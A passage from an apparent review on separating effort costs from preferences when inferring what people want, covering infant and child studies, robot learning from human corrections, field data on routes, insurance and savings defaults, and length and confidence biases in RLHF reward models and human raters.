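Infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had worked less for. Because the result held for height, steepness and width, Liu and colleagues conclude that infants represent cost as something more general than distance or height. They also compared several computer models of the infants' expectations, and only the model with both costs and rewards explained all three experiments and the earlier studies they considered.

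The evidence shows that infants rank the targets, but not that they calculate probabilities or know how much more one target is worth. The ramp result is also weaker than it looks from the average. The earlier conference paper, *What's worth the effort*, reports that the result came from infants who saw the surprising choice first. They looked at it for 28.7 seconds and at the other choice for 20.0. Infants who saw the choices in the opposite order looked at both for about 34.6 seconds.

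### Danger as a cost

Some path costs are not visible in the movement itself. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) kept the jumps identical and changed only the depth of the trench, and the character never fell. In a pilot, 19 adults judged that a trench's width affected the effort of a jump more than its depth did, so depth mainly changes what would happen if the jump went wrong.

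In the first experiment, 32 infants about 13 months old looked for 24.6 seconds when the character chose the target for which it had risked less, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the one for which it had risked more. In two further experiments, infants of about the same age also looked longer when the character jumped a deep trench although a shallow one was available. The second of these was an online replication with 42 infants, who looked for 22.4 seconds at the deep jump and 17.6 seconds at the shallow one.

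Younger infants, at 10 months, showed no clear sign of inferring value from danger. They looked longer at the deep jump in the laboratory but not in an online test with 40 infants.

Liu and colleagues describe two ways an observer could account for danger. One subtracts a fixed penalty for a dangerous action. The other multiplies the reward of each possible result by its probability and adds these up. Suppose a jump has a 2% chance of ending in a fall, which would lose the jumper 50 points. Both methods can give the jump a penalty of 1 point. But if a handrail halves the chance of falling, the second method lowers the penalty to 0.5, while the first leaves it at 1. The second method would also let a learner calculate a smaller penalty for a robot that a fall would barely damage. The infants' looking times do not show which method better matches how infants account for danger.

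### Failed predictions and rival readings

If infants think that others maximise reward minus cost, they should expect someone to choose whichever of two identical prizes takes less effort to reach. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, found no reliable evidence of this in 10-month-olds. The infants watched a character that could jump over a high wall or a low wall to reach a banana. In the first version, 24 infants looked slightly longer at the high jump (29.9 seconds against 27.1), and two statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether this supported the prediction. In a repeat without sound effects, another 24 infants looked at the high jump for 21.0 seconds and the low one for 25.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

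In a related test, infants watched a character that had always chosen bananas over strawberries choose between one banana and three. They looked longer when it went to the three bananas. If infants expect others to want more of something they like, they should have looked longer when it went to the single banana.

Schlingloff and colleagues offer two explanations that matter for reward learning. Infants may infer a goal from a person's action without comparing that action with the options the person rejected. Or they may have assumed that the banana behind the high wall was better, since the character was willing to jump for it. An observer who can always assume a reward large enough to justify the cost will never find an action surprising. The observer could recognize a costly choice as a mistake only if something independent limited the assumed reward, such as knowing that the bananas are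 identical.

Older infants do somewhat better. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) showed 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months a video, stopped it just before a character moved towards one of two identical balls, and tracked the infants' eyes. The infants spent 61% of their time looking at the balls on the closer one. To check that the closer position did not attract attention by itself, the researchers removed the balls and left only the doors in front of them, and the closer door received 53% of the looking time. The 61% was clearly above half and the 53% was not, but a direct comparison found no evidence that they differed. The researchers had planned both analyses in advance.

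A replication of *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions* raises similar doubts about what infants predict. It is the one attempt recorded in FORRT's entry for that study in a public atlas of replications. In 2019, Ganglmayer and colleagues repeated the study in several laboratories and found that infants anticipated the path a character had taken before, not its goal. This does not directly contradict the experiments on walls, ramps and gaps by Liu and colleagues, which measured surprise after the event, but it suggests that infants can use effort to interpret a choice before they can predict one.

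### Children who infer what someone cannot do

By the age of five, children can infer a preference from how choices change with distance. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. Although he had picked each snack once, the children said that he preferred crackers, because they gave more weight to the choice he made when the distances were equal. A reward learner could make the same inference by moving café B.

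Another experiment reversed the question. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and a second liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one. Both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither puppet had tried to climb. Only that puppet had a reason to climb, so its choice of cookies suggested that it couldn't.

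*Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015) reports these experiments as part of a series of four with 96 children aged five and six. The children could also design tests, choosing what to offer a puppet to learn about its hidden limits. Unlike watching the same choice again, such tests can distinguish a dislike of climbing from a dislike of crackers.

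Even two-year-olds consider how much effort an action takes each individual. They watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first attempt and another manage it only after several. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less able puppet to be nicer. Four-year-olds can also consider what someone doesn't know. After two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit and one said "yuck", the children inferred that this puppet had probably never tasted it before. An algorithm that assumed the puppet already knew the taste would wrongly infer from its choice that it liked the fruit.

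### Comparing the theory with adult judgements

Adults can give numerical judgements, which allow a stricter test. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults watched a character cross a map with two kinds of ground. On the way to its destination, the character could pick up an orange package, a white one or neither. The adults then judged how hard each kind of ground was for the character to cross and how much it valued each package. In one example, the model inferred from the route that blue ground was easier to cross than pink and that the white package was worth more to the character.

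*The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, a conference paper, found that a model that infers both costs and rewards matched people's judgements better than models that infer only a goal. Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The inner life of goals*, also concludes that the theory predicts with quantitative accuracy how people attribute costs and rewards. A good match is evidence about how observers think, but it doesn't show that they are right about other people's costs, since the characters on these maps are simple animations without private moods, habits or physical discomfort.

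### Robots that receive a push

Robots that learn from people need to make the same inferences, and designers have usually built in one kind of cost or limitation at a time. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy and colleagues had people push a robot arm during a task, for example to make it carry a cup closer to the table. The robot treats the push as evidence of what the person wants, rather than just returning to its old path. The model scores each push as the value of the resulting path minus λ‖u‖², where u is the force and λ is how much the person minds applying it.

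The penalty matters because people often stop pushing before the arm is where they want it. Suppose someone wants the arm 10 centimetres lower. If she lowers it by x centimetres, she loses (10 − x)² points for missing her target and λx² points for the effort of pushing. Her best choice is to lower it by 10/(1 + λ) centimetres, which is 5 when λ = 1. A learner with no effort term would infer that she wanted the arm only 5 centimetres lower, while one given λ would infer the full 10.

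The correction can fail if the robot assumes the wrong λ. By the same formula, a weaker person with λ = 4 stops at 2 centimetres. A robot that assumes λ = 1 concludes that she wanted 4. It would mistake part of the effect of her weakness for satisfaction with its path, so people who find pushing hardest would get the least of what they want.

### Options a person could not reach

Some people cannot give the demonstration they want to give, however hard they try. In *I Know What You Meant* (2021), Jonnavittula and Losey consider assistive robots whose users may be inexperienced, elderly or disabled. If a robot assumes its user could have demonstrated any movement, it will treat a shaky or incomplete demonstration as what the user intended. Jonnavittula and Losey propose that the robot instead compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, which the user could probably have given.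 They prove that underestimating the user's options gives the robot a better worst case than overestimating them.

If a person chooses without error, a robot that considers only some of her real options will make only true inferences, because she did prefer her choice to each of those options. If the robot adds options she never had, some of its inferences may be false. For example, if it includes café B on a morning when B is closed, it may wrongly conclude that she dislikes B. Leaving B off the list avoids this mistake, but the robot then learns nothing about B, even from mornings when B is open and she rejects it.

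Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, let the robot learn a person's abilities and goal together. In their test with 28 people, a person and a robot collected items from a shopping list that only the person knew. Each of them was unable to pick up certain items. The model splits what happens after an action into two factors:

P(next state | state, outcome) · P(outcome | action)

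The first describes the physical world and the second describes the person's ability, which the robot estimates by counting successes and failures. If it starts with a count of one for each and then sees one success and three failures, it estimates a 2/6, or 33%, chance of success. So a person who keeps leaving the water on the shelf may want it but be unable to lift it.

The robot also estimates what the person believes about the robot's abilities, because she may fetch a heavy item herself if she thinks the robot would drop it. The robot can also signal that it is unable to do something. Teams scored higher with this model than with a standard planner that had no model of ability, and Lee and colleagues found some evidence that people trusted the robot more. But the counts of success and failure grow only when someone tries, whereas the five-year-olds didn't need to see an attempt to identify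 the puppet that couldn't climb.

### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

A person may also choose badly because she is wrong about what her actions do. Suppose B is six blocks farther than A but she believes it is ten blocks farther. Her log odds of choosing B are 4 − 10 = −6, so she almost never goes there. A learner that knows her cost of 1 per block but assumes she knows the real distance will solve d − 6 = −6 for d, the difference between the coffees, and conclude that it is zero.

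Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. Their learner assumes that a person plans almost perfectly according to her own picture of how the world works, which may differ from reality. It proceeds in two stages:

1. The person performs tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. The learner finds the beliefs about the controls that best explain her actions.
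2. She performs a task with an unknown reward. The learner keeps the beliefs from the first stage and infers what she wants.

The first stage can go wrong if the person has performed only one task, because the learner can then explain everything she does by supposing she believes that every action leads straight to the best result. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by using several tasks with different rewards, or by assuming that she would have replaced each of her actions with another real action if she had understood the controls. The method could in principle work without known rewards, but they report that the right beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn. This difficulty illustrates the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from a planner.

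In a simulated grid world, a standard method learned the wrong rewards from demonstrators with false beliefs because it assumed their beliefs were correct. It learned accurate rewards once it was given their inferred beliefs. In a separate study, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to the ground. Their inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. The program then helped them by inferring where each player expected a key press to take the craft and choosing the action that would take it there. It could help without information about the player's final goal, but it would also carry out a step that the player took only to save effort.

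Recent methods still depend on outside information of this kind. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave their learner the drivers' rewards, and the method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) requires the designer to set a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall.

### Knowing which actions are tiring, and for whom

Human observers already have much of this information. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues divide it into facts that hold for nearly everyone and facts about a particular person. Most people find a long walk harder than a short one, and the last mile harder than the first. But a walk is harder for someone with a bad knee, and reaching a high shelf is easier for someone tall. A neighbour who sees the woman carrying shopping bags can raise his estimate of her cost per block before she makes any choice. The robots described above have to get that estimate from their designers or from extra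 demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that experience of walking and falling may help infants understand the risks that others take. They chose 13-month-olds for their danger experiments because younger infants have little of this experience. They did not test whether infants who walk earlier also understand danger earlier, so better memory or planning could instead explain the difference between the ages.

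Infants also seem to consider costs to a group. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) showed 32 fourteen-month-olds videos of characters working together. Each character's action was efficient on its own, but in some videos the combined actions were wasteful, and infants looked longer at those videos. An assistant needs to make a similar judgement while also allowing for one partner tiring more easily than the other.

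A designer could try to give a robot common knowledge about what people find exhausting or tedious by drawing on text, since people have written a great deal about it. The 2025 work on machine theory of mind that combines inverse planning with a language model suggests one way to do this. The robot would then have a reasonable first guess about how much an average person dislikes stairs, but it would still have to vary the stairs, or ask, to learn how much a particular person dislikes them.

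A reward model trained on people's judgements of what others want would also learn their mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may overlook costs they can't see, or assume that an action is as costly for others as it would be for them. A healthy person who finds the stairs easy may then wrongly conclude that a colleague who never comes up to visit doesn't like the people there.

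## Field data on routes, insurance plans and defaults

Companies and employers keep records of millions of real choices that people made with their own time and money. To separate a cost from a preference, the learner needs records in which one changes and the other stays the same. More data without that variation doesn't help. Road data provide this variation because drivers take different routes to the same place. Insurance and savings data provide it when some people have no earlier choice to fall back on, or when an employer gives people different defaults.

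### Routes to a known destination

Routes are the easiest case because the path cost is itself the quantity to be learned. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) matched GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to a map of more than 300,000 road segments. The records covered over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks, and this was the largest IRL problem they knew of at the time.

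Their model treats the destination as a place where costs stop, and applies the noisily rational rule to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(−cost of the path) / Σ exp(−cost of each possible path)

Suppose that arriving is worth D points to the passenger. Every path in the sum ends at the same place, so exp(D) multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels, and the learner doesn't need to estimate D. The café learner got the wrong answer because each walk led to a different coffee, so the value of arriving didn't cancel.

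Choices between routes with the same start and destination can't expose every error in the learned costs. Every route from a house to the airport has the same net climb, so if a learner added 2 points for each metre uphill and subtracted 2 for each metre downhill, no comparison between those routes would change. This is potential shaping, with h equal to twice the altitude. The error is harmless in a navigation app that only compares routes to one place, but it would mislead an assistant that used the same costs to choose between a café on a hill and one in the valley.

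Ziebart and colleagues described each path by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. They expressed the learned penalties in seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. For example, each road segment added a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discouraged routes made of many short streets.

They then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips not used for training. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. The overlap was at least 90% on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. The 79% figure is the average overlap, and far fewer whole paths matched, although Rawat and Rust describe the study as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths.

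Once the costs are known, the learner can also infer an unknown goal. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same researchers inferred destinations from partly driven routes. For example, a driver who passes the best turning for the airport is probably going somewhere else.

### What "better" means in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to the world's roads. They trained a reward function with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips, and reported a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality over a baseline that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it exactly matched the one the person took.

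| | Exact matches, hand-tuned costs | Exact matches, learned costs | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 15.9% |
| Mopeds and scooters, test cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24.1% |

By a more lenient measure, the overlap between the recommended and actual driving routes, the worldwide average rose from 69% to 72%.

"Better" therefore means closer to what people did. Barnes and colleagues did not measure whether people arrived sooner or were happier with the trip. They also used data from trips in active navigation mode, when the app was already giving directions. Some people probably followed a suggestion because that was easier than thinking of another route, so part of the match may reflect the app's earlier advice.

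Most of the improvement in predicting routes came from a more detailed reward function. In the test cities, the researchers' own planning method matched 45.5% of driving routes with the simplest reward and 50.3% with the largest. Allowing for noisy choices also helped, but how the planner did so made little difference. With the largest reward, three planners that allow for noise scored between 49.9% and 50.3%, while one that assumes drivers always take the best route scored 46.8%.

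The largest reward function includes a separate number for every road segment, so it can capture almost anything that affects driving. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. People drove through anyway, and the learner added a large positive reward to that segment to cancel the map's penalty. This gave the right route, but the added reward reflected a mistake in the map rather than a preference of the drivers. If someone corrected the map and kept the added reward, the total reward for that road would be too high.

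Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they removed noisy and poor routes, their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what people want. A shortcut that few drivers know about would look like a road that drivers dislike. An app that copied drivers' routes would then not suggest the shortcut to the people who would benefit most from it.

### Keeping the same health plan

An employee who renews the same health insurance plan every year may like it, or may want to avoid the effort of comparing plans. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, separated these explanations using records from a large firm that had replaced its health plans and required all its employees to choose again. Prices changed sharply the next year. Existing employees kept their plan unless they acted, while new employees faced the same prices but had no old plan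 to keep.

Suppose plan B is now worth $1,000 a year more than plan A to a typical employee, β is 1 per $1,000, and switching costs $2,000.

| | Net advantage of B | Log odds of B | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employees | $1,000 | +1 | 73% |
| Existing employees in plan A | −$1,000 | −1 | 27% |

A learner that saw only the existing employees and had no term for switching would infer that they prefer A by $1,000. The new employees' choices show that B is better by $1,000. Dividing the gap of 2 in the log odds by β gives the switching cost. To convert such a gap to dollars, Handel also had to estimate how employees respond to financial risk and how much medical care they expected to need.

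He estimated that the average employee acted as if switching plans cost about $2,000. Few people would demand that much to do an evening of paperwork, so the figure must also include the effects of not noticing the new prices, not understanding them or putting the decision off. It is less likely to include loyalty to a doctor, because the main plans covered the same doctors and differed in their financial terms.

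The comparison assumes that new and existing employees with similar characteristics have similar preferences. That assumption would fail if Handel had compared new employees with everyone already in plan A. Suppose switching is free, and half of all employees prefer A while half prefer B. Everyone in A would prefer it and stay, but half of the new employees would choose B. The difference would look like a switching cost but would come entirely from preferences. Handel could reduce this problem because he had data on the active choices existing employees had made at the earlier prices.

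An assistant that compares plans for an employee bears almost none of the $2,000 cost, so it should usually recommend the plan she would choose without that cost. But if every employee had such an assistant, prices would change. Handel simulated policies that reduce inertia and found that individuals chose better plans, but that this made adverse selection substantially worse. Adverse selection occurs when people who expect high medical bills gather in the generous plans, which drives up those plans' premiums.

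### Savings defaults assigned by lottery

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, to give 949 employees a new savings account. An open lottery decided whether 0% or 5% of each employee's salary went into the account by default. A second draw decided whether the firm would match 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved over six months. Employees could change their contribution by calling, visiting or texting the human resources department.

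Here is the share of employees who were saving two months later:

| Firm's addition to savings | Default of 0% | Default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

The 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points on average, and Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that a 50% match would have about the same effect. Because the lottery made the groups alike, a difference in preferences cannot explain the gap.

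Among the 161 employees who started at 0% with no match, only one began saving in the first two pay periods. When the six months ended, the firm removed all the matches and required everyone to choose, and 34% of those in this group who answered chose to save. Some may have changed their minds, but so large a rise suggests that many had wanted to save, or were at least open to it, before they had to choose. A learner that treated their early inaction as a preference would conclude that almost none of them wanted to save, which is probably wrong.

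Blumenstock and colleagues tested several explanations for why people stayed where the lottery had put them:

- *Advice from the employer.* Employees knew that the default was random, and only 6 of 472 actively chose the 5% rate. Most who opted in chose the maximum of 10%.
- *The trouble of making the change.* A call or a text was enough, and most employees said they understood how the account worked.
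- *Forgetting.* Text messages reminded employees of their current rate and gave the number to call, but only 6 of the 224 who received one switched.
- *The effort of working out what to save.* After a financial consultation, 54 of 469 people switched, or 11.5%.

The consultation also gave people a chance to switch, so it may have saved them a little trouble as well as some thought. But the part most closely linked to switching was help with calculating how much they would save at different rates. This suggests that the decision took mental effort that a record of phone calls and forms would not show.

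### The cost of opting out depends on the model

Blumenstock and colleagues also found that employees with stronger present bias were more likely to stay at the default. In their model, the effort of switching comes now and the benefit comes later. A present-biased person gives everything after today a weight b, which is less than 1. If v is the benefit of switching and c is the effort:

value of switching today = b·v − c

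value of switching tomorrow = b·v − b·c

Suppose v is $100, c is $40 and b is 0.7. Switching today is worth $30 to her, but switching tomorrow seems worth $42, so she may keep putting it off, as Alice did with her paper, and may never switch if there is no deadline.

A learner that assumes no present bias (b = 1) can explain her inaction only by an effort cost c of at least $100. If the learner instead uses her true b of 0.7, and each day's delay loses her 50 cents of the benefit, she will put off the switch whenever c is above 0.7 × 0.50 / 0.3, or about $1.17.

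In the economist Taha Choukhmane's work on retirement savings, the estimated cost of opting out also depends on what the model assumes about workers, including whether they can catch up later. Suppose a low default causes a worker to save $1,000 less this year than she would like. If the model treats that as a permanent loss of $1,000, only a large opt-out cost can explain why she did nothing. If she can save more next year and loses only $50 from the delay, a cost just above $50 is enough.

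More records of people staying at their defaults would not show which model is right. Separate evidence about planning can help, such as the present bias that Blumenstock and colleagues measured in the same employees.

### Years at a default

When someone keeps a default for ten years, each year she stays shows only that the alternative wasn't better by more than the cost of switching, so she isn't necessarily happy with the default.

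Suppose a learner thinks an employee is equally likely to prefer her default plan by $500 or to prefer another plan by $500. Let β be 2 per $1,000 and the switching cost be $2,000. The table shows how leaving out the switching cost changes the learner's conclusion.

| | Chance of staying each year if she prefers the default | Chance of staying if she prefers the other plan | Probability that she prefers the default after 1 year | After 10 years |
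|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner ignores the switching cost | 73% | 27% | 73% | 99.995% |
| Learner includes it | 99.3% | 95.3% | 51% | 60% |

Even 60% is too high if she doesn't reconsider the choice each year. If she put the renewal letters in a drawer, the learner gets no new evidence from the later years. In Afghanistan, switching had almost entirely stopped within two months, so the later pay periods mostly repeated decisions people had already made or avoided.

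Switching away from a default is much stronger evidence of a preference, for the same reason that a long walk to café B is. The employees who raised their own contributions from 0% to 10% must have cared enough about saving to justify the effort of working it out.

A default can also change what people want. When everyone had to choose at the end of the Afghan experiment, people randomly assigned to start at 5% were 10 percentage points more likely to continue saving than those assigned to start at 0%. They were also more likely to report that they had enough money to save. Blumenstock and colleagues suggest that the experience taught some of them how much they could afford to save. A learner that measured their preferences before and after this experience would get different answers that could both be correct.

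### The option to stop reading

Records of people continuing an activity are easier to interpret if they could have stopped at any point. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) studies 15 months of reading and payment records from a serial fiction platform. To continue a story, a reader must accept an access cost, such as a payment or a delay. Two groups of readers accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. One tended to pay and read on, and the other tended to wait.

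A reader who waits for an episode may like the story as much as one who pays, but mind the price more. A learner that counted only purchases would miss this. Lee, Sudhir and Wang used adversarial IRL and let the reward depend on both the action and the text of the episodes. Action-dependent rewards bring back the shaping ambiguity. Rawat and Rust explain that Lee, Sudhir and Wang therefore used quitting as the anchor action, with its reward set to 0 and no rewards after it.

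Rawat and Rust use the estimates to predict how readers would respond to different prices. Free access to weaker episodes can increase later purchases by readers who are willing to pay, because it helps them reach the better ones. They report that the platform would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. That pricing would make it harder to learn which episodes people like, because a learner that ignored prices would see readers stop at the best ones.

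As in the café example, a false anchor distorts the other estimates. If a reader's favourite television series returns and makes quitting worth 1 point more to her, the learner's estimate of the value of the episodes she reads will fall by about 1 point, although her opinion of them hasn't changed.

The method also assumes that readers correctly predict, on average, what kind of episode comes next, which Rawat and Rust consider doubtful in general. Suppose a reader continues after a cliffhanger because it leads her to expect an episode worth 5 points, when such episodes are usually worth 2. The learner treats her as expecting 2, so it needs another 3 points to explain her choice and may wrongly attribute them to enjoyment of reading.

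Changing the wait while the story stays the same provides a more direct test. In another study, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir examined a US fiction platform that shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series. They compared matched series, assuming that these would otherwise have followed similar trends. Shorter waits substantially increased reading by attracting new readers and keeping existing ones. Moderate cuts could also raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce it because some people who would have paid now waited instead. Those readers had been paying to avoid the delay, so their earlier purchases overstated how much they would pay for the story itself.

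## Ratings that train AI assistants

The readers of serial fiction chose for themselves, but AI companies usually pay people to compare answers on behalf of somebody else, which also takes effort. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but may need several minutes to check whether it is true.

### From a comparison to an assistant's behaviour

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

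1. A rater reads a question and two answers, and picks the better answer.
2. A reward model learns a score R for each answer, on the assumption that raters follow the noisily rational rule with β = 1.
3. Further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty with weight λ keeps it close to its original behaviour.

Raters usually judge whole answers, so it matters little here whether they judge by regret or by partial return.

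The third step has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/λ). When λ is small, a modest difference in score can therefore change which answer the assistant usually gives.

### What unchecked comparisons teach

Suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer is shorter in half of the pairs. Raters check 30% of the pairs and choose the correct answer in each. In the other 70%, they pick the longer answer.

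| | Raters who check (30%) | Raters who don't (70%) | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is shorter | Pick the shorter | Pick the longer | 70% |
| Correct answer is longer | Pick the longer | Pick the longer | 100% |
| All pairs | | | 85% |

Raters prefer a wrong long answer to a correct short one 70% of the time. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and uses only their relative length, it scores the longer answer ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 points higher. If raters check a share q of the pairs, this bonus is ln[(2 − q)/q]. Checking 60% of pairs instead of 30% would halve the bonus to 0.85, and only checking every pair would remove it.

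A reward model that can recognise correct answers also ranks the wrong long answer above the correct short one. Suppose a third of the pairs contain two correct answers, and raters who check those pairs choose at random. The model that best fits all the choices then gives an answer about 2.2 points for being longer and 1.5 for being correct.

Training the assistant exaggerates the error. If an assistant gives the long answer half the time before training, and the long answer gets a reward bonus of 1.73, training with λ = 1 makes it give the long answer 85% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With λ = 0.1, the odds are about 34 million to one in favor of the long answer.

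Hiring more raters makes this worse. If three raters vote on each pair, the wrong long answer beats the correct short one 78% of the time instead of 70%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note more generally that averaging removes random errors but not errors in the same direction. They suggest that stressful working conditions might cause raters to err in the same direction, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from people who rank answers.

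### Length in the labels and in the reward

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of this happened with three public datasets:

| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of learned reward with length | Average answer before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
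| Stack: votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD: labels generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

Another experiment replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the learned reward was used. The judges may themselves have favoured longer answers.

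These results don't show that raters took shortcuts. Under the worked example's assumptions, a 55.7% preference for longer answers would mean that raters checked 89% of pairs. Most of the bias on WebGPT seems to have come from the reward model, which had trouble learning most comparisons and relied on a few easy ones in which the longer answer won. No rater labelled RLCD, yet its reward model also favoured length.

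*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides better evidence about effort. One group of online workers marked errors in AI answers, and another rated the same answers for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, raters marked it down more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they agreed less about factual errors, which take work to find, than about refusals, which are obvious.

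The researchers then used hidden instructions to make some answers more assertive and others more cautious, and themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks are not a neutral standard. Still, the workers seem to have treated confidence as a sign of correctness.

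### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes a statistical control for style that the site's operators added to the ranking. The ranking already modelled the log odds of a win as the difference between two models' strengths. The operators added terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. They measured each difference relative to the two answers' combined total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500.

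When LMSYS controlled for both length and layout, length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the three layout features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. With these controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. When LMSYS controlled for layout alone, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

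*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made a similar correction to a ranking based on an AI model's judgments. It estimated which answer the AI judge would prefer if both were the same length. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's human voters also favoured longer answers, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge favoured them more than people did.

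Later leaderboards control for more factors. Arena added a control for an answer's sentiment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes one for loading time, which is a path cost for anyone who has to wait. But none of these controls can separate a shortcut from a real advantage. As LMSYS notes, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes some of the credit that answer deserves.

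### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed the answers instead of correcting the statistics. For each of five features, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each new version to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people compared each pair, and the majority preference was used.

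The choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, people mildly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models rewarded it (+0.36).

Lists were the exception, because both the reward models and people strongly preferred them, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of cases. In the reward models' training data, raters had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. This looks more like a correctly learned preference than an error. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that the reward models exaggerated. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples can create a significant bias even when they make up less than 1% of the data.

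The comparison has a weakness that matters for effort. For most of the features, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people $1 for three or four minutes' work on a single pair and required them to justify their choice. Nobody could judge more than three pairs in a study. The people who labelled the training data may have had less time, so part of the gap between people and reward models could come from comparing careful people with hurried ones.

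Newer reward models can err in the other direction, by penalising long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An unbiased model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at both lengths. An older model favoured the padded version, but several of the newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to score it below the wrong answer. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for longer answers.

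The preference for confidence remained. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the same words to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

### How long raters spend, and what they look at

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items from two datasets. They took 56 or 57 seconds per item on average, excluding long pauses. A person reading 240 words a minute could read about 225 words in that time, so a rater with two long answers would have little time left to check anything.

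Raters can work quickly without being careless. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people compare 60 pairs of stories, with median times per pair between 108 and 418 seconds. Leaving out the fastest rater, a professional reader, changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Speed may also do less harm in this task because judging a story requires no fact-checking. The response-time methods described earlier would have trouble interpreting fast ratings, since a quick choice can reflect skill, a strong preference or a shortcut.

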